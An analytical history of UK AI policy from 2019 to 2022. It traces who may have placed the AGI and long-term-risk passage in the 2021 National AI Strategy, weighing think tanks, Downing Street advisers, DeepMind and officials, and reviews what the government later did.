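The all-party parliamentary group held five events on managing technological risks, at which CSER researchers spoke, and later ran a launch event for *Future Proof*. Brian and Hilton reported that more than 32 MPs and peers attended the online launch of Hilton and Baylon's risk management paper in February 2021. Senior civil servants from the Cabinet Office also attended, including some from the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which planned for national emergencies.

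The group's staff also wrote speaking notes for Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP and one of the group's vice-chairs, and helped her apply for a Commons debate on global security. In May 2021 she called for a national risk assessment that looked 25 years ahead, using words the staff had drafted. She also endorsed *Future Proof*.

The group's clearest success was in the House of Lords, where it joined Rees and 16 other members in persuading the House to set up a special committee on how Britain assessed and planned for risks. The committee was one of only three of its kind set up in 2020. Unlike the all-party group, it could call for evidence from the government and would get an official reply to its report. CSER researchers submitted evidence to it.

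CSER's Ó hÉigeartaigh also discussed resilience to extreme risks with the cabinet minister Penny Mordaunt and the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat between May and September 2021, according to CSER (2022). CSER did not report whether they discussed AI or whether they met before the strategy was published. It wrote that *Future Proof* had been well received "at the highest levels" but did not say by whom.

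There is even less evidence of contact with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), one of the two departments behind the strategy. In its case study, the University of Cambridge gave "advising civil servants" at DCMS as an example of the all-party group's influence. It did not say who the officials were, when they received the advice or what it was about. The subject may have been AI, since DCMS shared the Office for AI with BEIS, but the department had many other responsibilities.

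The university listed a statement from someone who worked for the group as evidence for that part of the case study. It also had a reason to emphasise such contacts, because the national assessment rewarded research that had effects outside academia. It wrote the case study before the strategy came out, so it made no claim about the strategy's passage on AGI.

Some of the APPG for Future Generations' own reports are more convincing because they include failures. Before the 2019 election, researchers at FHI and CSER signed a letter to party leaders and the people drafting their manifestos, but the group found no evidence that the letter had made any difference. A plan to approach Downing Street fell through after a last-minute veto. By May 2020 the group had "not yet led to any concrete changes in UK policy or law".

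A year later Brian and Hilton claimed two successes, neither of which was about AI. The UK government had promised to review its approach to risk assessment, and the Scottish government planned to appoint a commissioner for future generations. They thought the review was probably a result of the risk management paper, but this is hard to test because the pandemic had also given ministers reason to review how they assessed risks.

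### The cost to present-day problems

One objection was that this work took attention away from people AI was already harming. An official who spends a month on AGI can't spend that month on software that wrongly stops someone's benefits. Future harms are also uncertain, while a person who has lost money to a faulty program can show what happened.

Chivers thought people readily accepted near-term problems such as biased algorithms but found it harder to believe that AI could go "disastrously badly wrong". He argued that Covid-19 had shown the value of preparing for unlikely but plausible disasters. Even if the researchers in his surveys had overstated the danger tenfold, he said, the chance of catastrophe within his children's lifetimes was more than 1 per cent. This is a good reason to spend something on the risk, but it doesn't settle how much attention the government should move from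 other problems.

Ord and colleagues wrote that "even our current AI capabilities" could lead or contribute to extreme risks. Several of their proposals would also have helped with ordinary failures. For example, an expert in the Home Office could find faults in a system for sorting visa applications, and routine stress-testing could reveal that a hospital's software was easy to hack. Alignment research, which they justified mainly by the dangers of very capable systems, was less relevant to ordinary failures.

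They also argued that policymakers already talked often about bias, transparency and accountability but spent very little on safety researchers' other concerns. The government's record up to mid-2021 supports them. Its ethics guide and the CDEI's reviews dealt with present-day uses of AI. Ministers had been slow to act on some of that work, including the CDEI's call for compulsory transparency, but there is no sign that they were working on AGI instead. At that point the objection was a reasonable warning about the future, but it did not describe what had happened.

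### A small network with good access

A second objection was that a few people with money from a few donors could reach ministers and officials more easily than most citizens or charities. The network was small. Seven of the eight contributors to the chapters of *Future Proof* worked at or were affiliated with FHI or CSER, and the eighth, Leung, sat on CLTR's board. Hilton wrote the chapter on risk management while working for the parliamentary group that helped launch the report. Rees, who endorsed the report, had co-founded CSER and was a member of the group. Another endorser, the former defence secretary Lord Browne, was a visiting researcher at CSER.

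A busy minister could easily have mistaken this for agreement among independent organisations. The proposals would also have brought jobs and research funding to the authors' field. The National Extreme Risks Institute, for example, would have needed experts on extreme risks, and many of the best-qualified people in Britain worked with the authors.

Brian and Hilton answered that the group was "not a lobby group". They said that it offered non-partisan support, that any influence it had came through MPs and peers, and that many other all-party groups relied on charities or companies for money. This is only partly convincing, because in the same report they described campaigning for a bill and drafting an MP's speech. The University of Cambridge also wrote openly of CSER's "lobbying activity".

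The network's expertise was a better defence. Chivers thought only the United States had comparable expertise, and he wanted the government to make more use of Britain's. Other interests also had access. The head of DeepMind advised the Office for AI, and company executives sat on the AI Council. A group with fewer than two full-time staff was a modest presence by comparison, and parliamentarians did not have to take its advice.

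The group was also fairly open about itself, publishing its donors, its costs and a breakdown of how its staff spent their time. Ministers published less about Hassabis's appointment. *Future Proof* sets out what Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther asked for, but neither the university nor the group published what DCMS officials were told in private conversations.

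## How interested was Downing Street in AGI between 2019 and 2021?

Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 to November 2020, had written about the dangers of AGI on his blog a few months before he took the job. But there is little public evidence that he made AGI a priority in office, where he pushed for research funding, better use of data and a different kind of civil service. He left ten months before the government published the National AI Strategy.

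### What Cummings wrote about AGI

Cummings had been a special adviser at the Department for Education and had run the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 referendum. On his blog he wrote long, digressive essays about why governments fail. In March 2019 he posted *On the referendum #31*, which is mostly about how armed forces buy and manage new technology, but the last part deals with AGI and alignment. He called himself "extremely non-expert but interested".

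Cummings began with the disagreement over when AGI would arrive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had given a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028 and thought that human extinction would "probably occur". Two physicists Cummings had consulted thought AGI would probably need dozens of Nobel-level ideas and was more likely to take 50 to 80 years than 20. Cummings did not choose between these views, but pointed out that even the best researchers misjudge their own fields. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Cummings concluded that people should put more resources into reducing the risks now, while the experts still disagreed.

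Fermi's mistake is a good reason to prepare for surprises, but it is a selective example because the breakthrough came sooner than he expected. AI researchers had often expected breakthroughs too soon, as the AI winters showed.

Cummings cited an analysis of how much a country might spend on a single AI experiment. It set the ceiling at about 1 per cent of American GDP, or roughly $200 billion, based on the cost of the Manhattan Project. The largest experiment so far had probably cost $10 million, and costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, they would reach the ceiling in five or six years.

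Cummings objected that money had never limited the Manhattan Project, because the general in charge could have had more. He thought a better guide was American defence spending at the height of the Cold War, which was at least five to eight times higher as a share of GDP. On the analysis's own figures, raising the ceiling by that much would let costs grow for only about another year. But his main point was that if the US government believed China was winning, both countries might spend heavily on a technology that neither knew how to control.

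He also saw a conflict between secrecy and openness as ways of making research safe. Secrecy is dangerous because small teams can't foresee all the consequences of their work and outsiders can't warn them. Internet security had improved because outsiders could look for flaws and report them. But that method depends on trial and error, and there might be no second attempt after the first AGI. Cummings quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American alignment researcher, who said that with something smarter than yourself "you have to get it right on the first try". Cummings asked whether this left everyone "snookered" and offered no solution. He was also willing to bet that China and Russia were already spying on DeepMind, so secrecy might fail anyway.

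He had little faith in politicians, many of whom he thought still did not understand television. He wanted powerful people to work differently, and he wanted a new global institution to deal with nuclear, biological and AI risks, along with a campaign to win public support. He said he had a specific project in mind and would write about it separately. But he did not suggest anything a British minister could have done immediately, such as funding alignment research.

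Cummings wrote that the few people who took AI safety very seriously had "almost zero overlap" with government. He was working in Downing Street less than five months later.

### Science, data and forecasting

On 2 January 2020, three weeks after Johnson won a large majority, Cummings used his blog to recruit "data scientists, project managers, policy experts, assorted weirdos". The post opens with a quotation from Yudkowsky, whom Cummings described as an "AI expert", but the quotation is about government and does not itself show an interest in AGI. Yudkowsky argued that many governments stay stuck because each able person knows that joining alone would make little difference, so too few join to change anything. Cummings hoped to get round this by hiring a group.

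AI appears in the recruitment post as a tool. Not Even Wrong, a blog by the mathematician Peter Woit, quotes Cummings's list of the areas where he saw the most to gain, which included the science of prediction and "data science, AI and cognitive technologies". He wanted "Seeing Rooms", control centres where ministers could follow live data, and forecasting tournaments, in which people estimate the probability of future events, such as two countries signing a trade deal by December, and organisers score them on the results. The best forecasters could give ministers a more reliable estimate than one adviser's hunch. Cummings's categories of recruit ranged from economists to "weirdos and misfits with odd skills", but none was for AI safety.

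Woit complained that Cummings wanted help to control the government without saying what he would do with it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) makes a similar criticism. Its reporters spoke to 17 IT contractors, former government employees and members of Cummings's team. These sources said he planned a unit in No 10 that would use live data to find out which departments were doing badly. Neither he nor his team ever explained what policies would follow.

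These interests could have led to work on AGI. A team that could track hospital admissions could also have tracked what AI systems were able to do, and forecasters in a tournament could have predicted when a machine would pass a particular test. There seems to be no public evidence that anyone in Downing Street did either.

Cummings's later accounts of his priorities also omit AGI. In *Why I went to No10 in summer 2019*, Cummings (2021) explained why he had joined a prime minister he thought unfit for the job, citing a "chance to improve science, defence, Whitehall and more". The Covid-19 inquiry published only the part of the post before the paywall, which doesn't show what "more" meant.

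In a podcast interview about four years after he arrived in Downing Street, Patel's *Dominic Cummings*, Cummings listed the "actually important things" that No 10 should keep working on during a crisis. They included science and technology, productivity, the Ministry of Defence and procurement. He did not list AGI separately, though it could have come under science and technology. He had not lost interest in alignment, as elsewhere in the interview he treated the career of the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck as an example of AI misalignment.

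Cummings also had very little time. Brexit dominated his first six months, and Covid-19 took over from March 2020. By his own account, in the weeks between, he wanted No 10 to concentrate on large, slow problems, while Johnson wanted to make friends with the journalists they had angered in 2019. Cummings gave this account after the two had fallen out, and it flatters him, but it plausibly explains why a distant risk would have received little of the prime minister's attention.

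### The people around him

Ben Warner, a data scientist who had worked with Cummings on the Leave campaign, became a special adviser in December 2019. According to the Bureau, his job was to reorganise how the government used its statistics. He wanted to link household data held separately by different departments, including education, income, benefits and health records. New Zealand had already done this, and its officials later combined tax, transport and household data to predict how Covid-19 would spread. The work was ambitious, but it concerned information the state already had and did not require a view on future AI.

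His brother Marc ran Faculty and sat on the AI Council. Cummings called Marc Warner one of the most ethical people he had ever met, although a source told the New Statesman that Cummings was fond of superlatives and that it was hard to know how close the two men were. In March 2020 Downing Street brought in Faculty, alongside the American company Palantir, to build a Covid-19 data dashboard for the NHS and government officials.

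Even this practical project met resistance. Johnson wanted detailed figures on the NHS's performance sent directly to No 10. Sir Simon Stevens, the head of the NHS in England, reportedly asked what use the prime minister would have for them, and Downing Street got a simpler version.

In March 2020, Cummings also informally consulted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, about Covid-19. This was separate from Hassabis's role as an adviser to the Office for AI.

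Neither Hassabis nor Cummings seems to have published an account of a conversation about AGI from this period. The contacts they have described were about the pandemic. They could easily have talked about AGI too, since Hassabis's company was trying to build it and Cummings had quoted Hassabis's co-founder on human extinction a year earlier.

James Phillips answered the January 2020 advertisement and became the prime minister's special adviser on science and technology. The Bureau was therefore wrong to report that the advertisement's only tangible result was that Downing Street hired two men and quickly fired them over their views. Phillips's later account is the best evidence that people in No 10 discussed the dangers of advanced AI.

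### Johnson at the United Nations

On 24 September 2019, two months after becoming Prime Minister, Johnson gave a speech about technology to the United Nations General Assembly. UN News' *UK’s Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019) reported that it was mainly about "the looming threat of artificial intelligence run amok", but the text of the speech does not support this.

*PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019) was mostly about data and surveillance. Johnson imagined a city full of sensors that could find a driver a parking space but also watch every citizen around the clock. He asked whether machines alone should decide who got a mortgage or an operation, and how anyone could "plead with an algorithm". Ministers had been discussing similar worries about fairness and privacy since 2017.

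Johnson's passage on AI consists of three short questions. He asked what AI would mean, and whether it would bring robots to care for the elderly or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He then asked whether synthetic biology would produce "terrifying limbless chickens". He was joking about people's fears of new technology, and soon afterwards rejected "anti-scientific pessimism" and called himself "profoundly optimistic".

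Near the start, Johnson came closer to the concern about AGI. He said that people had controlled earlier inventions such as the steam engine, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". His example, however, was how hard it is to hide one's thoughts from Google. A company knowing too much about its customers is a serious problem, but a different one, because people still run the company.

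If Cummings influenced the speech, it still did not include his argument about AGI. Six months earlier he had complained that pictures of the Terminator dominated the media debate about AI, and had called the UN "worse than useless" for managing such risks. Johnson invited governments to a summit in London the following year to agree global principles for new technology that would protect freedom, openness and pluralism. He did not mention keeping control of very capable systems.

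### From ARPA to ARIA

The day after Johnson's speech, scientists and officials met in Downing Street to discuss an idea that Cummings cared about much more, a British version of DARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet when it was called ARPA. Cummings's office sent the invitations and the science minister, Chris Skidmore, chaired the meeting, according to Times Higher Education's *Dominic Cummings’ science obsession* (2019). The government's chief scientific adviser and the head of UKRI also attended. Cummings's mantra, "Get Brexit done, then Arpa", which the journalist John Naughton recorded in Memex's *Cummings*, puzzled his colleagues.

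Cummings had proposed a civilian DARPA in 2014, naming energy and quantum computing as possible fields. He admired the agency mainly because its managers had picked talented people, given them money and largely left them alone, whereas he thought most research funders preferred to control mediocre projects. An ARPA manager could simply decide that a mathematician was worth backing, while a British funder might ask her to predict the practical benefits of a proof she had not yet found.

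Some researchers were wary. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford neuropsychologist who attended an earlier meeting on mathematics, thought Cummings wanted to bypass the research councils and choose what to fund himself. Jack Stilgoe of University College London said Cummings had a "Hollywood view of scientist-as-hero". Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield, was less worried, as long as any new agency was a limited addition to the existing system.

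Cummings's enthusiasm for ARPA was also in tension with his fears about AGI. In March 2019 he had warned that small teams could create something terrible because they couldn't foresee where their work would lead. ARPA's method gives such teams more money and less supervision. It could produce a breakthrough in alignment, but it could just as easily help someone build a more powerful system. *On the referendum #31* discusses both ARPA and AGI but does not explain how to get the breakthrough without the more powerful system.

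The agency became ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI* describes it as Cummings's creation, with £800 million to distribute. The idea was largely his, but he had left before ministers introduced the bill in March 2021, which became law in February 2022. Parliament exempted ARIA from the usual procurement rules, left it outside the Freedom of Information Act, and allowed it to favour projects with a high risk of failure.

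AI safety does not seem to have been part of the case for founding ARIA. Cummings did not mention it in his 2014 proposal, and the Act does not tell the agency which fields to fund. *Future Proof*, by Toby Ord and his co-authors, suggested that ARIA might fund alignment research, but the bill was already in Parliament by then. ARIA itself chose the subject when it started an AI safety programme in 2024.

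### After November 2020

Cummings walked out of Downing Street on 13 November 2020. The table sets the main events against that date.

| Date | Event | Was Cummings in Downing Street? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | He writes about AGI and alignment | Not yet |
| 24 September 2019 | Johnson speaks to the United Nations | Yes |
| 25 September 2019 | No 10 hosts a meeting on a British DARPA | Yes |
| 2 January 2020 | Cummings advertises for "weirdos" | Yes |
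| March 2020 | He consults Hassabis on Covid-19; Faculty starts work on the dashboard | Yes |
| January 2021 | The AI Council recommends a national AI strategy | No, he left two months earlier |
| Late February 2021 | Ministers are still considering the idea | No |
| 22 September 2021 | The government publishes the strategy | No, he left ten months earlier |
| February 2022 | The ARIA Act becomes law | No, he left 15 months earlier |

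Cummings had therefore left before ministers agreed to write a strategy, so he is unlikely to have shaped the AGI passage from inside government, although colleagues who remained may have shared his concerns.

In *Mind games*, an essay for the *Spectator*, Phillips (2023) recalled that his team in No 10 often spoke to researchers at the leading AI companies and became increasingly worried. The researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligent AI than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened because their systems did things they could not understand or predict, and they did not know how to control them.

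This is the strongest public evidence of concern about AGI in Downing Street, but it has weaknesses. Phillips did not name the researchers or their companies. He published the essay in October 2023, just before the government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, and was arguing for independent audits of new systems, possible limits on computing power and "kill switches". By then ChatGPT had made such warnings familiar, so he may have remembered the alarming conversations better than the reassuring ones.

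Phillips also thought that ministers had paid too little attention to AI risk. Tony Blair and William Hague made a related criticism in their 2023 report, but Phillips was a lead author, so the report is not independent support for his view. The government's own publications are better support, because its main AI documents did not mention AGI until September 2021.

He did not claim in the essay that his team had changed any policy between 2019 and 2021, as someone who only wanted to look far-sighted might have done. He also did not say when the conversations took place. If they happened before November 2020, the prime minister's most powerful adviser could have heard the warnings from his own team and left no public record of acting on them. If they happened in the following months, officials were preparing the strategy at the time.

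## Who got the AGI passage into the strategy?

No public document shows who put the AGI passage into the National AI Strategy. The most likely explanation is that one or more officials in the Office for AI already took the risk seriously and used ideas that researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and CLTR had been promoting. This is an inference from the text and a few known contacts, and nobody involved has confirmed it.

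Someone had the idea for the AGI passage, someone wrote it up in civil service language, and someone senior decided to keep it. One person could have done all three, or they could have been done by three people who never met.

### Four tests

A serious candidate had to be active while officials were writing the strategy, roughly from March to September 2021, and had to have access to those officials. The case for a candidate is stronger if they had already used similar words or made similar proposals, and much stronger if someone who took part says they were responsible.

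Timing can rule people out but can't show that anyone got the passage into the strategy. Access isn't much better evidence, because dozens of people could talk to the Office for AI. Shared wording is stronger evidence, as long as the match is unusual. Two students can both write that the First World War began in 1914 without copying, but a teacher would be suspicious if both wrote 1941.

### *Future Proof* and the strategy compared

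Of the possible sources, CLTR, CSER and FHI come closest to the strategy's wording, through *Future Proof*, which Ord and colleagues wrote partly with the strategy in mind. The table compares the strategy's commitments on long-term risk with the closest proposals in that report. It splits the Office for AI's assessment in two because the assessment's two examples match different proposals.

| Commitment in the strategy | Closest proposal in *Future Proof* | How unusual is the match? |
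|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning to raise awareness of AI safety | Better foresight in AI research | Not very; the CDEI's remit already included horizon scanning |
| Assess long-term risks, including by evaluating technical expertise in government | Bring technical experts into government | Fairly; many people wanted more expertise, but not usually for this reason |
| Assess long-term risks, including the value of research infrastructure | Free computing power for safety research and socially beneficial uses | Fairly; the strategy reviews general computing needs elsewhere |
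| Work with security bodies and leading researchers on catastrophic risks | Work with outside experts on extreme risks | Not very; the Integrated Review had already raised catastrophic threats |
| Monitor progress in AI more precisely and promptly | Track progress in AI | The closest match, though others already tracked it |
| Consider narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue | None | No match |
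| Review emerging technologies in the National Resilience Strategy | Include extreme risks in resilience planning | Not very; the government had already promised the resilience strategy |
| Support safety through AI theory | Fund research on alignment and three other safety problems | Not very; ministers named none of the four |

Even the reasons given for monitoring AI are similar. Ord and colleagues warned that AI was advancing fast and that the government could become "overly reactive". The government cited the speed of AI developments and wanted a "more precise and timely approach". But Ord and colleagues wanted their tracking team to work alongside existing projects at the CDEI, the OECD and Stanford University, so an official could have come across the idea in several places. The government cited Stanford's annual AI Index elsewhere in the strategy.

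The combination of these ideas is better evidence than any single match. Ord's *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee, proposed an AI risk unit in BEIS to work on safety research, foresight and progress tracking, and bringing technical experts into government. In consecutive sentences of the strategy, ministers promised to evaluate technical expertise and monitor progress, and in the next paragraph they discussed research that would support safety. The resemblance is notable, though anyone listing sensible first steps might have chosen the same subjects.

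Four of the eight AI proposals in *Future Proof* have no counterpart in the passages on AGI: keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, changing the definition of autonomous weapons, setting up a Defence Software Safety Authority, and stress-testing computer systems throughout their lives. These omissions are only weak evidence against the report's influence, because three of the four were matters for the Ministry of Defence, which was preparing its own AI strategy. If officials did use *Future Proof*, they took some of its subjects but left out the sums of money.

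Ministers also did not copy the language of Ord and colleagues, whose chapter on AI referred to "human-level" AI. Ministers used "Artificial General Intelligence" and "more general AI" instead. Both used "extreme risks", but so did other people in British policy debates. The strategy's "non-human-aligned" is awkward because it could describe a system aligned with something that isn't human, and Ord usually wrote "unaligned". A specialist would probably also have avoided the remark about a system that "wakes up". The passage reads more like the work of a generalist who had done some reading, or of several people editing one another.

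In the strategy's notes, the UK government cited Stuart Russell's book and his article with Allan Dafoe, an FHI research associate, but nothing that CLTR, CSER or FHI had published. An official could have found both works without speaking to anyone in Oxford or Cambridge.

### A link to the drafters

Jess Whittlestone is the clearest documented link between these researchers and the Office for AI. She contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof* while a senior research fellow at Cambridge. According to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team* (2021), she had advised several parts of government, including the Office for AI and the CDEI.

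CLTR did not say when she advised the Office or what about. Her field was AI ethics and policy, so they may have discussed algorithmic bias and not AGI. CLTR announced her appointment as head of AI policy on 17 December 2021, almost three months after the strategy came out, and she was due to start the following March, so any influence she had on the strategy came from her work at Cambridge. Until that December, CLTR's only staff were its two founders.

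### The case for other candidates

Dominic Cummings is the weakest candidate, although he had written more about AGI than anyone else in Downing Street. He left before ministers had agreed to produce a strategy, and his blog post on AGI contains nothing like the strategy's list of commitments. His former colleagues are more plausible, because special advisers could comment on officials' drafts. Phillips recalled that his team in No 10 was worried about what AI researchers told them, but did not mention the strategy in his essay.

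The AI Council had the best-documented access, through its quarterly meetings. The UK government credited it with "a key role in reaching a National AI Strategy", though that credit was for the strategy as a whole. The Council's Roadmap, published a few months before the strategy, did not mention AGI, so if the passage came from the Council, it probably came from one member speaking privately.

The case for Demis Hassabis is that he could have got the passage included. He had the expertise and two possible routes, his own role as adviser to the Office for AI and his colleague Lila Ibrahim's seat on the Council. Officials were certainly paying attention to DeepMind, as they gave a whole box in the strategy to AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but the box praised a scientific success. DeepMind seems to have published no proposals to the British government that resemble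 the commitments on long-term risk, and Hassabis did not raise the subject when he welcomed the strategy.

The security agencies had a more formal route. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) and Wilton Park, a Foreign Office agency that hosts policy discussions, ran workshops on AI strategy for senior officials from across Whitehall. GCHQ and the CDEI supported the workshops, according to RUSI's *UK Government’s Future UK AI Strategy*. Participants were supposed to share lessons and work out how to combine existing guidance on AI into a single approach for the public sector.

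GCHQ had called machines with general intelligence science fiction that February, so it is an unlikely source for a statement that the government took AGI seriously. But somebody had to agree that the "national security apparatus" would help to consider AI as a top-level security issue. An academic could have suggested this but could hardly have promised it for the agencies. Security officials may therefore have shaped or approved that commitment, even if they had no part in the rest.

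The remaining candidate is the Office for AI itself. Its officials easily meet the tests of timing and access, because the Office published the strategy and would have handled the drafts. They do badly on the test of earlier wording, because the government's previous main AI documents had not mentioned AGI. The strategy names no authors and gives only a general DCMS email address for enquiries.

There is still good reason to think that somebody inside government was sympathetic. An outsider can send a paragraph to a civil servant, but can't keep it in the document while two departments comment on the drafts. The AGI material appears in two chapters, and in one of them ministers answer the objection that it sounds like science fiction. Someone had to defend a passage like that, or at least nobody important could have objected to it. The text doesn't show whether that person had worried about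 AGI for years or had been persuaded that summer.

### Who has claimed credit?

The most direct claim appears in a short answer on an online discussion forum, whose writer said that *Future Proof* had influenced government policy at the highest levels. The only evidence given is that the strategy discusses the risk from AGI and gives the Office for AI a job to do about it. This is circular, because the passage shows that ministers said something in line with *Future Proof* but not why they said it.

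RUSI made a rival claim that its workshops were "likely to have played a part in the timing and formulation" of the government's plan. Its claim was more careful than the forum writer's, and it could point to meetings with officials. But RUSI wrote this before the strategy was published, so it can't have been claiming credit for the AGI passage, and it did not list AGI among the workshops' subjects.

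Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had the most obvious reason to claim credit for the passage, but they did not. In their joint statement, they said they were "pleased to see" the strategy and found its attention to longer-term challenges "particularly pleasing". They were "delighted" that the government would work with leading researchers and offered to support that work "however we can", which makes them sound like outsiders hoping to be involved.

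They also picked out four commitments: horizon scanning, monitoring progress, safety research and more computing power for academics. All four overlap with requests in *Future Proof*. Ord, one of its three lead authors, almost certainly knew this, but he and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not say that the ideas were theirs.

Their silence doesn't prove that they played no part. If an official had privately asked one of them for help, saying so in public could have embarrassed the official and made him or her less likely to talk to them again. It would also have weakened their praise of ministers for "taking a leadership position".

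CSER had less reason to be discreet about its own work, but its highlights for September to December 2021 don't include the National AI Strategy. They do include five policy reports and CSER's prominent place in the House of Lords report on extreme risks. The omission is weak evidence against a direct role for CSER. Research centres like to show that they have influenced governments, but a list of highlights is short, and CSER might not have known whether its advice was used.

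The evidence on the parliamentary group for future generations is even less helpful. Brian and Hilton published their report on its impact in October 2021, but it covered only the period up to the end of June, so they had no reason to include the strategy, which came out in September.

No official who worked on the strategy seems to have explained in an interview or memoir how the passage got there, and no freedom of information release or funder's account of a grant appears to settle the question.

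### The verdict

| Candidate | Active at the right time? | Access to the drafters? | Similar earlier wording? | Word from someone who took part? | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR, CSER and FHI | Yes | Some; Whittlestone had advised the Office for AI, but the date and subject are unknown | Yes, especially the combination of proposals | No claim of authorship | Strongest for the ideas |
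| Downing Street advisers | Cummings no; others possibly | Likely, but undocumented | Cummings had written about AGI, but without similar proposals | Phillips recalls concern, but does not mention the strategy | Very weak for Cummings; weak for the others |
| AI Council members | Yes | Yes, regularly | No | The government credits the Council in general terms | Weak |
| Hassabis and DeepMind | Yes | Yes, formally | No similar proposals | None | Weak |
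| Security agencies | Yes | Yes | No; GCHQ was dismissive of AGI | RUSI claims a general influence for its workshops | Weak for AGI; better for the security commitments |
| Officials in the Office for AI | Yes | They worked there | None published | None | Strongest for the drafting |

The two strongest cases are compatible. An official who was already interested in AGI would have been a likely reader of *Future Proof*, and might well have spoken to the few people in Britain who worked on the subject. This would explain why the passage put a familiar group of proposals in unfamiliar wording, and why the researchers welcomed it without claiming credit for it.

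The main rival explanation is that the same official had read Russell's book and thought up some reasonable first steps. Progress tracking and technical expertise were familiar ideas in 2021. The combination of proposals makes outside influence more likely than not, but it can't show which person or organisation supplied them, and it is not enough evidence to claim that *Future Proof* caused the passage.

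The most useful record would be the successive drafts of the chapter containing "The longer term", with officials' comments and the accompanying emails, which would probably settle the question. If the passage appeared in the first draft, it would point to someone in the Office for AI. If it arrived in August with comments from No 10 or the Cabinet Office, the case for Downing Street would look much stronger. Notes of meetings with CLTR, CSER, FHI and DeepMind would show whether any of them had suggested text.

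The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology inherited the Office for AI's work, so a freedom of information request would start there. The department could try to withhold the drafts to protect policymaking, but it would have to weigh that against the public interest. The argument for secrecy also weakens as the policy ages. Anything GCHQ supplied would be much harder to obtain, because the law gives the security agencies' information special protection. Otherwise, the surviving papers should reach The National Archives in the early 2040s.

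## What did the government do about long-term AI risk before 2023?

By the end of 2022 the government had made little visible progress on its commitments on long-term AI risk. It had started a review of the country's computing power, and the Ministry of Defence had acknowledged that AI might bring "extreme and even existential risks". But there is no public sign that the government had set up the horizon scanning ministers promised in the strategy, or finished the Office for AI's assessment of long-term safety.

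### The record at the end of 2022

The table gives the position on 31 December 2022. "Not publicly known" means that officials may have done the work without announcing it.

| Commitment | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning for AI safety | Not publicly known | No announced team, remit or start date |
| The Office for AI's assessment of long-term safety and risks | Not publicly known | No published assessment, and no published review of technical expertise |
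| A review of the value of research infrastructure | Partly done | A computing review was under way, but it covered general needs |
| Closer monitoring of progress in AI | Not publicly known | Published research measured the AI industry instead |
| Work with security bodies and researchers on catastrophic risks | Partly done | The Ministry of Defence acknowledged such risks and planned studies, but published no findings |
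| AI as a top-level security issue | Partly done | The Ministry of Defence made AI a priority; decisions elsewhere may be secret |
| A review of emerging technologies in the National Resilience Strategy | Not done as promised | The Resilience Framework that replaced it was about emergencies in general |

UKRI had not launched the research programme that would "support safety" either.

The UK government first reported on its progress since the strategy in the AI Action Plan of July 2022, which would have been the natural place to report on horizon scanning. The plan covers work from across Whitehall, including items as minor as a National Careers Service profile of an AI data scientist's job and the Rural Payments Agency's updates to its map of England's crops. It does not mention horizon scanning, catastrophic risk or AGI. Since the plan included such minor items, it would probably have included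 a new team watching for dangers from AI, unless the team was secret or too small to be worth mentioning.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Defence Safety Authority, which sets and enforces safety rules for the armed forces, was already following developments in AI and would examine how to assure military systems that used it. This could help prevent a drone from crashing during an exercise, but it was a poor substitute for making the government as a whole more aware of AI safety, as the National AI Strategy had promised.

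In its consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK Government claimed to have been the first government to publish an assessment of advanced AI's capabilities and risks, citing a 2023 paper. If that is correct, the Office for AI had published no such assessment by the end of 2022. It could have written an internal assessment, but nobody seems to have mentioned one.

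The government measured AI mainly as an industry. The Office for AI published estimates of how widely businesses would adopt AI and how much they would spend on it, and officials were gathering new data on the size of the sector. These figures could help ministers judge whether the strategy was good for growth, but they did not measure what the newest systems could do. In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single program that could play video games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato was far from AGI, but it was an early example of the "more general AI" that ministers had said they took seriously. It also came from a London company, but the Action Plan published two months later does not mention it.

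### What the Treasury paid for

The Spending Review of 27 October 2021 was the first chance to fund the strategy. The government planned to raise public research spending to £20 billion a year, but it seems to have announced nothing specifically for horizon scanning or long-term AI risk.

Rodden had promised that the Action Plan would cover the level of investment in AI. The published plan credited the Treasury with funding fellowships and doctoral centres, setting rules for the new visas, and extending research tax relief to the cost of data and cloud computing.

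Some fellows and doctoral students might choose to work on safety, but the tax relief did not favour safety work. A company training a more powerful model could benefit from the relief as easily as one testing a model for dangerous behaviour.

### The Ministry of Defence and existential risk

The government's clearest statement on extreme AI risks after the National AI Strategy came in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which ministers had promised for December 2021 and published on 15 June 2022. The ministry twice committed to considering "extreme and even existential risks which may arise". The National AI Strategy had referred only to "extreme risks" from AGI.

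The ministry also said it would look for these risks by following trends in AI through its own science programme and outside experts, and would share what it learned with the government's central science and technology bodies. It planned to use war games, imagined scenarios and red-teaming, in which people play the part of an enemy. It also wanted to work with universities and civil society on "strategic studies" of AI.

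Part of the plan was to learn from finance, where firms compete fiercely but rules limit sudden shocks. Some stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to find out what is happening. Two navies with automated defences might need a similar pause if each side's software began reacting to the other's within seconds.

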